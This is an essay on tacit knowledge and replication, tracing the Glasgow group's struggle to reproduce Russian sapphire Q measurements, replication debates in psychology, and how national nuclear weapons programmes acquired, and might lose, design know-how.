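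In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions but could not get above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him about this, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said.

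The Glasgow team still believed Checkhov. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and the group spent ninety hours in the laboratory in a week. In mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such result in the West. They then got a similar result on sapphire grown in America, which showed that the Russian crystals were not the explanation for the high Q. Later a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

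### What the Glasgow group learned

To measure Q, physicists hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating with an electric field and watch the vibration die away. Any energy that escapes through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q. Nearly all the skill lies in preventing these losses.

The Glasgow physicists learned from watching Checkhov to use a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. They had been pumping air out for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for about half as long and accepted a worse vacuum, because he could learn most of what he needed at higher pressure and save the best vacuum for a final measurement. He replaced their steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk. He also kept making tiny adjustments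 for days after the Glasgow group would have accepted a repeated low value as the answer. The group's leader told Collins that they had learned patience most of all.

The thread also needed grease where it touched the crystal. With too little, the thread stuck and slipped, and with too much, the crystal wobbled. One method was to grease a thicker Italian thread with lard, wipe it, hang the crystal in it, and take the crystal down again. This left a thin track of grease on the sapphire for the fine silk to sit in. The other method was to run the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Only some people had suitable skin, and the Glasgow experimenters began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. One experimenter could tell by looking at a track that it had slightly too little grease, but he could not state the right amount.

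Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) tells a neater version of this story, in which Western laboratories struggled for years with lubricants until they noticed a Russian rubbing thread on his nose. The editorial uses the greasing as an example of something whose importance neither teacher nor pupil realises. This does not fit the facts in Collins's paper. The Glasgow group used lard and skin grease interchangeably, and a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, states that a fatty film such as pork fat is important at the points of contact. The book also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, though Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing.

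Two of the tricks were in print fourteen years before anyone in Glasgow made them work. The book did not convey how much they mattered compared with the other things that might have been wrong. An experimenter who already knew the answer could have stressed these points in a page or two. The amount of grease is harder to describe, but a photograph of a good track next to a bad one might have helped a good deal. Collins found nothing in the case that resembled the tacit knowledge that is hardest to put into words, such as the ability to speak grammatically without knowing how.

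He also briefly mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group reported independently replicating the Russian results with a tungsten wire. This deserves more attention than he gives it, because if the Australians really managed without Russian help, a visit was not the only way to get a high value.

### Why trust decided who kept trying

People who fail to repeat a result decide whether to keep trying based on whether the result seems real. A physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers take so much patience to line up that people wouldn't believe they worked unless they already knew it. Similarly, someone who thought cycling took a minute to learn would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles cannot be ridden.

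The Glasgow group had never seen a high value, either in Moscow or at home, when they decided to trust Checkhov. They trusted him because the measurement improved when he changed details in Glasgow, and got worse after changes he had warned against. This was evidence of skill that did not depend on the disputed number. Collins concludes that trust leads to successful replication as well as following from it, but he has only one case, in which the trusted person turned out to be right. If the Moscow figures had been wrong, trusting Checkhov would have wasted even more of the group's time.

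Collins proposed an easy way to help laboratories that cannot arrange visits. Experimenters should publish how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many runs a practised team still needs. A reader who knew that the first success had taken more than a hundred runs would not give up after twenty. Few authors publish these figures, presumably because doing so would look like an admission of weakness by the conventions of scientific writing.

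### The experimenter's regress

It is easy to tell whether a TEA laser works, because its beam is strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, but a builder whose laser fails may have no idea why. Thornton explains that often the only direct test of a component is whether the whole laser works, and it can't work until all the components do. Thornton calls this the experimenter's regress. Collins defines the regress as a deeper problem, in which scientists disagree about what success would look like, whereas the laser builder at least knows that the device has failed.

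In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first instruments meant to detect gravitational waves and claimed to have found some. In 1972 Collins drove 7,000 miles around North America to visit laboratories, hoping to compare this work with laser building. While crossing Nevada, he told Physics Today, he realised that he could not make the comparison because he had no way of telling which detectors worked.

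Suppose a second laboratory builds a detector and finds nothing. The detector is bad if there are gravitational waves strong enough for it to pick up, but if there are none, it may be good, and Weber made a mistake. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether there are such waves, but the natural sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result. Repeating the experiment does not help, because each side can say that the other did it badly.

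Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that scientists can then choose between conflicting results only by judging the competence of the experimenters. Once enough scientists agree, they have settled together whether the theory is right, which experiments are reliable and which experimenters are skilled. "Only" seems too strong, because by Collins's own account Weber's critics had to persuade other physicists that he had made mistakes in his statistics and in handling his data. Two people who disagree about gravitational waves can still check a calculation together. That may not end the dispute, but it gives them some evidence about competence that doesn't assume either of them is right about the waves.

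Sapphire measurement mostly avoids the regress, even though it too lacks a visible sign of success like the laser's smoking wall, because the errors run in one direction. Energy can leak out of a vibrating crystal in many ways, but very little could feed energy in at exactly the right frequency, 40,000 times a second. A sloppy experimenter therefore gets a low value, and a high value is a sign of skill, unless somebody has cheated or the measuring system is faulty. Collins compares the measurement to building a laser and contrasts it with a search for telepathy, where careless work tends to produce positive results.

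Where scientists have no agreed sign of success, "you lack the skill" is an explanation available to anyone whose result other people cannot repeat.

### Replication in psychology

Psychologists have faced this problem on a large scale since the early 2010s, when attempts to repeat several well-known experiments failed. A Nature editorial cites the biologist Mina Bissell, who warned in 2013 that a drive to replicate findings could unfairly discredit research that depends on techniques learned at the bench. One remedy the editorial mentions is to record procedures on video, as the Journal of Visualized Experiments requires scientists to do.

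*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* (2019) tries to measure the effect of skill using a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. The project's organisers had classified the studies beforehand by how much expertise it would take to replicate them. Studies that needed moderate or high expertise had original results similar to those of the other studies, but when other teams repeated them, most of the effects were close to zero and a few were much larger. The paper suggests that important differences in method were a significant cause of the failures. But the data fit equally well with the explanation that demanding experiments produced more false results in the first place. Many of the original researchers also helped to design the repeat studies, which should have reduced any loss of know-how.

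For *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed sixteen Dutch-funded replication studies in psychology and neighbouring fields, interviewed the leaders and about twenty other researchers, and observed six of the projects as they ran. Many of the replicators had expected to follow the original protocol exactly, but they soon found that it was ambiguous or left things out, and many had to consult the original authors. One said that her team could not have reproduced the analysis without talking to them, even though the paper was good. Modern protocols, written with openness in mind, did not solve this. The manager of a laboratory in several large joint studies still had to arrange a video call to have one explained.

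Most of these gaps were relational, in Collins's terms, since an author could fill them by answering a question. But answering questions was not enough to train the people who ran the experiments. One research assistant had to learn to be strict and cold enough to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants, so that they knew how it felt. Another assistant, learning to use an eye tracker, was told that she had to "get a feeling for it" and should practise on a roommate. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence of tacit skill, and it probably is. But nobody compared trained experimenters with people who had only read the instructions, so the study doesn't show how much the training changed the results.

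People's reasons for repeating an experiment also affect how long they keep trying. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, distinguish replication to test whether a claim is true from replication to use the result in one's own work. The laser builders wanted a beam, so they had good reason to ask for help and try again. A psychologist whose attempts to replicate a claim keep failing has to stop at some point and report the failure, and the original author can then blame the replicator's lack of skill.

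The Dutch researchers tried to settle that argument in advance. They wrote down what they would do and what would count as success, often asked the original authors or other experts to approve the plan, and only then collected data. In one project the original success rate had been 98 per cent. The team argued over whether 50 or 75 per cent would be enough the second time, and chose 75 partly because reviewers might find the lower figure too lenient. Fixing the criteria beforehand makes it harder to change them to suit the results, but someone still has to choose them. In a study that ran in several laboratories, the result met the agreed criteria in most of them but not all. Some members of the team then argued that the criteria had been too strict and that every laboratory had reproduced the effect. Others insisted on keeping to the registered criteria. They all accepted the data but spent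 a long time debating how to word the paper.

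## What happened when countries tried to copy the atomic bomb

Countries that tried to build atomic bombs had very different amounts of help from people who had already built one, and a nuclear test leaves little doubt about whether a device worked. Their histories are therefore useful for finding out what documents alone can convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared them in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They reasoned that if written knowledge were enough, a country with a detailed description and the necessary fissile material (the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in the explosion) should find the rest straightforward. If unwritten know-how matters, the country would have to work much of it out again, and its bomb might differ from the original even if it meant to make a copy.

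### The underestimate at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, set up a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the first atomic bombs. The basic idea of the weapon was already in place when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the laboratory's first recruits in April 1943, and some leading physicists thought little else remained to be done. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once the fissile material was available.

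Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, guessed in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

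Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of near the reactors that made it, but much of it came from jobs that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to get one major component from the Army or Navy, but nobody made anything suitable. They hired an entomologist and other biologists because they needed people used to handling very small samples. They also had to work in a branch of physics that few of them knew well, and their first attempts were too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion, came to Los Alamos and supplied most of the simple, intuitive arguments that made the problem understandable.

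Taylor's help is a good example of know-how arriving with a person, but the laboratory's worst setback came from a missing fact. In the spring of 1944 its scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors differed in a crucial way from the tiny samples they had studied before. Anyone could have described the difference in a sentence once somebody had measured it. That July they abandoned one of their designs, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned. The history of Los Alamos shows that the physics of 1943 was not enough to build a bomb, but we can't use it to separate the role of unwritten skill from that of discoveries nobody had yet made. Later programmes are a better test, because by then those discoveries had been made.

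### Livermore, where the documents were open

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Staff with the right clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written. But relations between the laboratories were bad, which made it harder to work together in person, and few people at Livermore had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The laboratory grew out of a group of about forty people at Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists with recent doctorates.

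Livermore's first test, in March 1953, was so weak that the tower holding the device was still standing afterward. The staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but Los Alamos photographers took pictures of it first. The second test, eleven days later, also failed. A hydrogen bomb tested in April 1954 produced less than a tenth of its expected yield, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

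Dennis treats this as an excellent example of how little documents help, even when the readers are capable and live in the same country as the authors. The evidence is weaker than Dennis suggests, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two devices used a new material, and an experienced team might have failed with them too. The relevant experiment would have been to rebuild an existing bomb from the files, which nobody at Livermore tried. Livermore did have one advantage as a test case, because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material and so spent none of the two and a half years before its first success producing its own.

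### The Soviet copy

The Soviet programme came much closer to building from documents alone. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received these papers in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

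The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and took slightly longer to build its copy than the United States had taken to build the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the new design laboratory, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Engineering seems to have caused more trouble than nuclear physics, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to take charge of the engineering work. The people involved considered the finished device very close to the American bomb but not identical.

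Khariton later wrote that Fuchs's information had done little to reduce his team's experimental work, because they "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". He had reason to play down what his country owed to spies. His team may also have repeated experiments to check that the stolen papers were genuine, which they would have had to do however complete the papers were. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, wrote that espionage had provided very important guidelines. The historian David Holloway believes that it saved the Soviet Union months or even years (summarised in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years.

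Moscow also had more material than historians knew of in 1995. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. If so, the Soviet team still needed four years even with better documents than historians had thought. But in that time it also had to create an entire atomic industry, which it would have needed however well it understood Fuchs's papers.

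### The British copy

Britain had both documents and people to draw on. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked in different parts of Los Alamos, some in central roles. When a 1946 American law ended the collaboration, the British had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying for the Soviet Union had given him an outstanding memory of the work, and he had also taken papers with him.

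When Britain began its project in 1947, it intended to copy the American bomb and avoid repeating what the manual's compilers called "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but the project still took five years. In 1944 planners had imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 there were more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

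The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain the principle clearly, but they knew much less about how to make them. The mission had not covered all of the laboratory's work, and people who had seen a finished part had not necessarily seen it made. Detailed numerical results had stayed in America, so the British had to repeat the experiments. Serious problems remained until the last year, and the team solved some only just before the test.

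The British bomb also stopped being a copy. The team worried that crews could set off the weapon by accident if they finished assembling it in the air, so in September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design despite a strong wish to keep to something that was known to work. The team changed it again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi take such departures as a sign that copying is hard. But the first change began with a safety requirement that the Americans had not had, and a team with perfect instructions might have made it too.

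Britain's experience also fits poorly with the idea, supported by the laser study, that personal contact matters most. Even with its Los Alamos veterans, Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only papers. Resources probably explain much of the difference. Stalin gave the bomb enormous priority, while the British project had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff and had less to spend on producing fissile material. An atomic bomb is also a much bigger undertaking than a laser. No member of the British mission had seen all of Los Alamos at work, whereas a visitor can see a whole laser in an afternoon.

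### France and China

The French programme had no comparable help. The French scientists in the Manhattan Project had worked on producing fissile material, not on weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that France tried to copy an earlier bomb. The weapons project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and about three times as many two years later. France tested its first device in February 1960, five years after it set up its weapons research centres, which was as long as Britain had taken with a manual and a group of veterans.

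MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in 1995 that China had had no significant personal contact with a successful design team, but the case has become less clear since then. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb, but never delivered it. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". In 1960 two of the designers left behind shredded papers, which the Chinese managed to read and found useful.

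Later accounts describe more Soviet help. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a Soviet delegation came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain to Chinese scientists how to make a nuclear weapon. The Wilson Center lists warhead design and production among the areas where the Soviet Union assisted China. China still had much less help than Britain, and its first bomb took about nine years and the work of several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants whom the government had trained to prospect for uranium and refine it.

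The dates below are those of MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the entry on China's contacts takes the later accounts into consideration.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years between | First hydrogen bomb test | Personal contact with an earlier design team | Attempt to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | No | Yes |
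| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | No | No evidence of one |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 1967 | Some, from Soviet advisers | No |

All four later countries took longer than the United States, even though each started with more information than the Americans had in 1942. That would be surprising if building a bomb were mostly a matter of information. But the two countries that tried to copy were not clearly faster than France, and the country with the most personal contact was not the fastest. Five cases with such different budgets can't show how much copying or personal contact helped.

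### Pakistan, Iraq and Libya

Information about more recent programmes is poorer because all were secret. American officials said China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly one that China had successfully tested in 1966. Pakistan apparently still needed several years to master the design. One official remarked that having a cookbook does not mean the first cake will turn out well. Dennis, also citing news reports, adds that China supplied Pakistan with enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982.

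If both reports are right, Pakistan is a better test than the Soviet Union or Britain, because it was given a proven design and the material for it and still couldn't build a bomb quickly. However, the evidence consists of press reports and comments by officials of a government that opposed the programme. It does not establish how hard Pakistan tried to use the gift, or when it could first have assembled a weapon.

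Much more is known about Iraq, because international inspectors dismantled its programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had money, plenty of computing power and a fairly large technical workforce. Its scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much specialised equipment from Western companies. They had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on one they could build. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the view that the programme's weak point was a lack of skilled people, and conclude that buying equipment does not remove the need for tacit knowledge.

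Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, instead blames Iraq's failure on bad management. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the programme, set impossible deadlines and made teams compete by duplicating each other's work. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the team building centrifuges to enrich uranium, how long the first one would take. Obeidi expected it to take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive rotor cracked on its first run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had not produced any weapons-grade uranium.

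Libya bought everything on offer from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology to several countries. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its programme in 2003, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates. Dennis points out that it is unclear who in Libya could have used it. Hymans regards the crates as evidence that the Libyan state could not run any technical project.

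Hymans supports his argument by comparing dedicated weapons projects started before and after 1970. All seven countries that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they had needed about 17 years. Far more information was public by then, so a shortage of documents cannot explain the slowdown. A shortage of tacit knowledge doesn't explain it well either, since the early countries mostly had no experienced designers to learn from. Export controls may account for part of it, but Hymans notes that the slowdown began at least twenty years before governments enforced them seriously.

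Management and know-how are hard to separate. A team without experienced colleagues has to learn by trying things, noticing what went wrong and admitting it to each other. Obeidi's team had 45 days and a boss whom nobody dared to tell the truth, so it could hardly learn anything from a cracked rotor. On this view, Stalin's Soviet Union succeeded partly because, as Holloway found, its physicists kept a good deal of autonomy within the project. Iraq may have lacked tacit knowledge in 1991 because its leaders had spent years preventing people from acquiring it.

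### The evidence against the thesis

The most direct evidence against a large role for tacit knowledge is that the first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked into rumours of a failed Indian test before the successful one in 1974, and an informed source told them the rumours were false. If bomb design depended mainly on a feel gained only by watching real explosions, newcomers should have failed at least some of the time, because they had never seen one of their own designs explode.

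North Korea has since provided an exception. Hymans describes its first test, in 2006, as essentially a fizzle, and says that the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. One country's failure among so many successes is not enough to save the argument, though it does show that success is not automatic. A better reply is that the successful countries prepared at great length. Fissile material cost so much that it made sense to spend years testing everything else first, and a team could learn a lot from those tests without a nuclear explosion. But this would also mean that capable people can acquire the necessary skill by themselves.

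Hydrogen bombs are a second difficulty for the tacit knowledge argument. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France was slower than the United States. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates China's first successful test to December 1966, which shortens its interval to two years and two months. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step than for building the first atomic bomb, and the designers they interviewed were more confident that written knowledge covers it. The later countries may have been faster because they had just trained teams on the atomic bomb, but the Americans had such a team too.

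The times in the table also combine two jobs, designing a weapon and producing fissile material. Apart from Livermore, every successful programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi could document had to do both, and production was usually much the larger task. At Hanford, where the Manhattan Project built its plutonium reactors, the construction workforce alone reached 45,000, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The Soviet Union might have spent its four years building factories, with the design ready for much of that time. MacKenzie and Spinardi say nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken, and they give no estimate.

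Even the practical problems that held up each programme can be interpreted another way. Most were in engineering and metallurgy, and perhaps the physicists lacked only explicit knowledge that engineers already had in their textbooks. When Khariton's laboratory brought in General Dukhov, it may have benefited from his experience, or only from his knowing what to look up. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record supports the first explanation, but they call this conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on had not been investigating the question.

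So the programmes support the claim that a country with a description of a bomb still has a lot of work to do before it can build one. They give much less support to the stronger claim that most of that work consists of acquiring tacit knowledge.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Livermore ran an experiment that did not involve production. American officials had begun to worry about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons next, and called the unknown next country the "Nth country". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to find out what a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could achieve using only unclassified information.

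The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the record. The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to produce a credible design from published sources, without using any classified information. They could use the laboratory's library and have calculations run on its computers.

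The organisers took tacit knowledge seriously, although they did not use the term. The participants could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, because an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" in conversation might have told them that they were on the wrong track. They therefore lacked the kind of help that the laser builders had got from visits.

The work took three years instead of the planned one, and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The laboratory concluded that the physicists had designed a credible nuclear weapon. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer who oversaw the records of the experiment, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

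Experienced designers judged the device on paper, and nobody built it. The participants assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories and factories to make it. The experiment therefore left out the building stage, where the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble. The result shows that people can design a weapon without tacit knowledge from earlier designers, but not that they could make one.

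The participants were not typical either. Frank said that the three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had a great deal of research published in the two decades since the war. Even so, their result is strong evidence about how hard it is to design a bomb on paper. Oppenheimer estimated in 1942 that the design would take about six theorists, which was far too low, but by the mid-1960s two or three beginners were enough.

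Frank did not conclude that documents are sufficient. In his introduction to the briefings on the experiment, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer.

### Centrifuges without foreign help

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the State Department, has made a more serious challenge to the idea that newcomers need experienced help, focusing on the production of fissile material. Most countries that have sought such material in recent decades have chosen the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium useful for weapons from the rest. For a study published in 2014, Kemp examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said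 that technology had once been a barrier but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that many or most developing countries could now match those resources. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 countries out of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help. Unlike the Livermore design, these machines were built, so Kemp's cases cover the step from paper to working hardware.

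The early history of advanced gas centrifuges depended heavily on Gernot Zippe, who had developed a centrifuge while captive in the Soviet Union after the war. Wood, Glaser and Kemp describe in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* how American intelligence agents found him after his release in 1956 and how he came to the University of Virginia to repeat his Soviet work. That work led to new generations of centrifuges in the United States and in the European countries of the Urenco enrichment consortium. Khan worked at Urenco, and Pakistan appears to have learned enrichment through him. In both cases, the design arrived with someone who had been close to the work. Libya later received machines without such people and left them in crates.

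Kemp attributes the change to countries' growing abilities, since the technology has stayed the same. Building a centrifuge may still take unwritten skill, but more countries may now have engineers and machinists who learned it in ordinary industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly argue that civilian nuclear power can provide experience useful for building weapons. South Africa's international cooperation on nuclear power, for example, made its engineers more competent without directly helping its weapons programme. A country can therefore acquire the missing skills without contact with foreign weapons designers, so the need for tacit knowledge is less likely to keep such weapons from spreading.

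Kemp does think that states still face one difficult requirement, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries that could not do this. Hymans agrees about the requirement, although he stresses how slowly recent programmes have gone, while Kemp stresses how easy the machines have become.

### A delay more often than a barrier

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a nuclear weapons programme rather than stopping it. The programme is likely to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond. Dennis expects a country to be difficult to stop if it has the resources, gives the weapon priority and already has a civilian nuclear industry, and he cites North Korea.

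This view fits the record better than either extreme. The Soviet Union and Britain both had to redo work that the Americans had already done, and both built a bomb. Iraq and Libya failed before producing weapons-grade uranium, so we can't tell from their failures whether a lack of design skill alone would have stopped them. Dennis does not say how long the delay is, and we can't work it out from the chronologies.

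Newcomers also have the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible. Before the war ended, doubt about this was a real obstacle. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, set up three committees of the National Academy of Sciences to study whether uranium could be used in a weapon. Only the third stated explicitly that a weapon might be ready within a reasonable time, and Bush then sought President Roosevelt's approval. He received it in October 1941, around the time Germany decided against a comparable programme. Until 1945, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify such an expense.

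The explosions of 1945 proved that an atomic bomb could be built. Partly for this reason, and partly out of fear of the West, the Soviet Union almost immediately turned its modest research effort into a top-priority programme. The Smyth Report, an official American history published that year, disclosed which fissile materials the project had produced. Later programmes could therefore concentrate on one production route, whereas the Americans had funded several in case some failed. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might not need highly developed industry to build one.

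MacKenzie and Spinardi compare knowing that a task is possible to seeing an older sibling ride a bicycle. Watching does not teach a child to balance, but it makes the first few falls less discouraging. Similarly, the Glasgow physicists kept working on their sapphire because they trusted the Moscow result. Such knowledge may also partly explain why other countries later developed hydrogen bombs so quickly. Deep doubts about whether the early designs could ever work had helped delay the Americans, but after 1952 other countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

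## Whether nuclear weapons design can be forgotten

A country that already has nuclear weapons can lose know-how if the people who have it retire and nobody replaces them. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this possibility in their 1995 study, which also compared the national programmes. Between 1989 and 1991 they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos and Livermore. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so the designers described how they worked but not the details of particular weapons.

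### What the codes left out

By the late 1980s designers relied heavily on computer programs called codes, which typically had between 100,000 and a million lines. The underlying physics was well established, but nobody could calculate an explosion from basic principles alone. One designer said it was impossible even to write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. By one estimate, the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 per cent.

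The designers therefore adjusted each code to fit past nuclear tests, and did not use a new one until it reproduced earlier results. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. Even a close match did not show that a model was right, because instruments mostly recorded the combined effect of everything that happened in a very short time. Several models could fit the same test, and one of them might be completely wrong under other conditions.

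Experienced designers filled the gap with judgement. They had a feel for which approximations to trust and how much a weapon's age, temperature or production quirks would matter. Newcomers learned this by working beside senior designers and having their proposals criticised. They became useful after about five years and were fully trained after about ten. One interviewee thought there were about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy.

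One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". His failure is better evidence that the knowledge is tacit than the general remarks about art and feel, since he wanted to write it down and had the clearance. But he may have meant only that the book would go out of date faster than he could revise it, which would show that writing the knowledge down was a lot of work rather than impossible.

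### When two weapons count as the same

It also took judgement to decide whether two items made to the same design were really the same. Some of a weapon's thousands of parts always picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture. Scrapping or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories reported the damage to the laboratories and asked whether it mattered. Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon.

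The question became harder when a factory had to rebuild an old weapon. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) told Congress on Livermore's behalf, in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, that an exact copy was impossible. Batches of material vary, suppliers go out of business, and new safety rules ban old materials. Plant workers also learn to fill gaps in the specifications, which can never cover everything they do. In tests, two recently manufactured warheads, one of them a rebuilt older type, had released less energy than experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications, and even afterwards the designers could not explain why.

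Miller and colleagues used these two shortfalls to argue that the United States had to go on testing. The shortfalls also show the limits of judgement, because the designers had as much experience as anyone could have and still got the answer wrong, which they found out from a test. A laboratory that stops testing therefore loses a check that its best people could not replace even while they still worked there.

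### The uninvention thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that such losses could add up to what they called the uninvention of nuclear weapons. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Designers acquire and prove their judgement through nuclear tests, so once testing ends, no new designers get that experience.
2. The designers who have it retire and die.
3. Their drawings, reports and codes survive, but a newcomer could not design and build a weapon from these alone.
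4. After a long enough gap in design and production, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted such weapons would have to reinvent them, which need not be any easier than inventing them was.

They compared this to making stone tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of chipping flint, but nobody can be sure they do it the same way.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis is more modest than its name suggests. They accepted that people would still know a bomb was possible and would still have skills from civilian nuclear power, both of which would make reinvention easier. They also could not rule out that a crude weapon would take much less skill than the sophisticated ones their interviewees had designed, and those designers said that older, bulkier designs left more room for error. They did not predict that a long gap in weapons design would occur.

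The first two steps also lead to a separate problem, which could arise much sooner. Weapons in storage change as their materials decay and technicians replace old parts. Before long, the people who decide whether these changes matter will never have seen a design through to a test. A country in that position might no longer have grounds for believing its weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought an accidental loss of this kind was quite plausible, even if no government ever chose to disarm.

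### The moratorium of 1958

The United States had already stopped testing under a three-year voluntary moratorium that began in 1958. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to rely more on the codes during the moratorium and grew more confident in them. One recalled that "you start[ed] to believe your calculations", and that younger staff believed them even more after some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service.

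These people described something closer to overconfidence than to forgetting. Nobody seems to have felt they knew less than before. In 1995 a senior designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of having excellent judgement. Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, repeats the remark in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It*. If the designer was right, asking staff how sure they are can't show a laboratory whether it has lost judgement.

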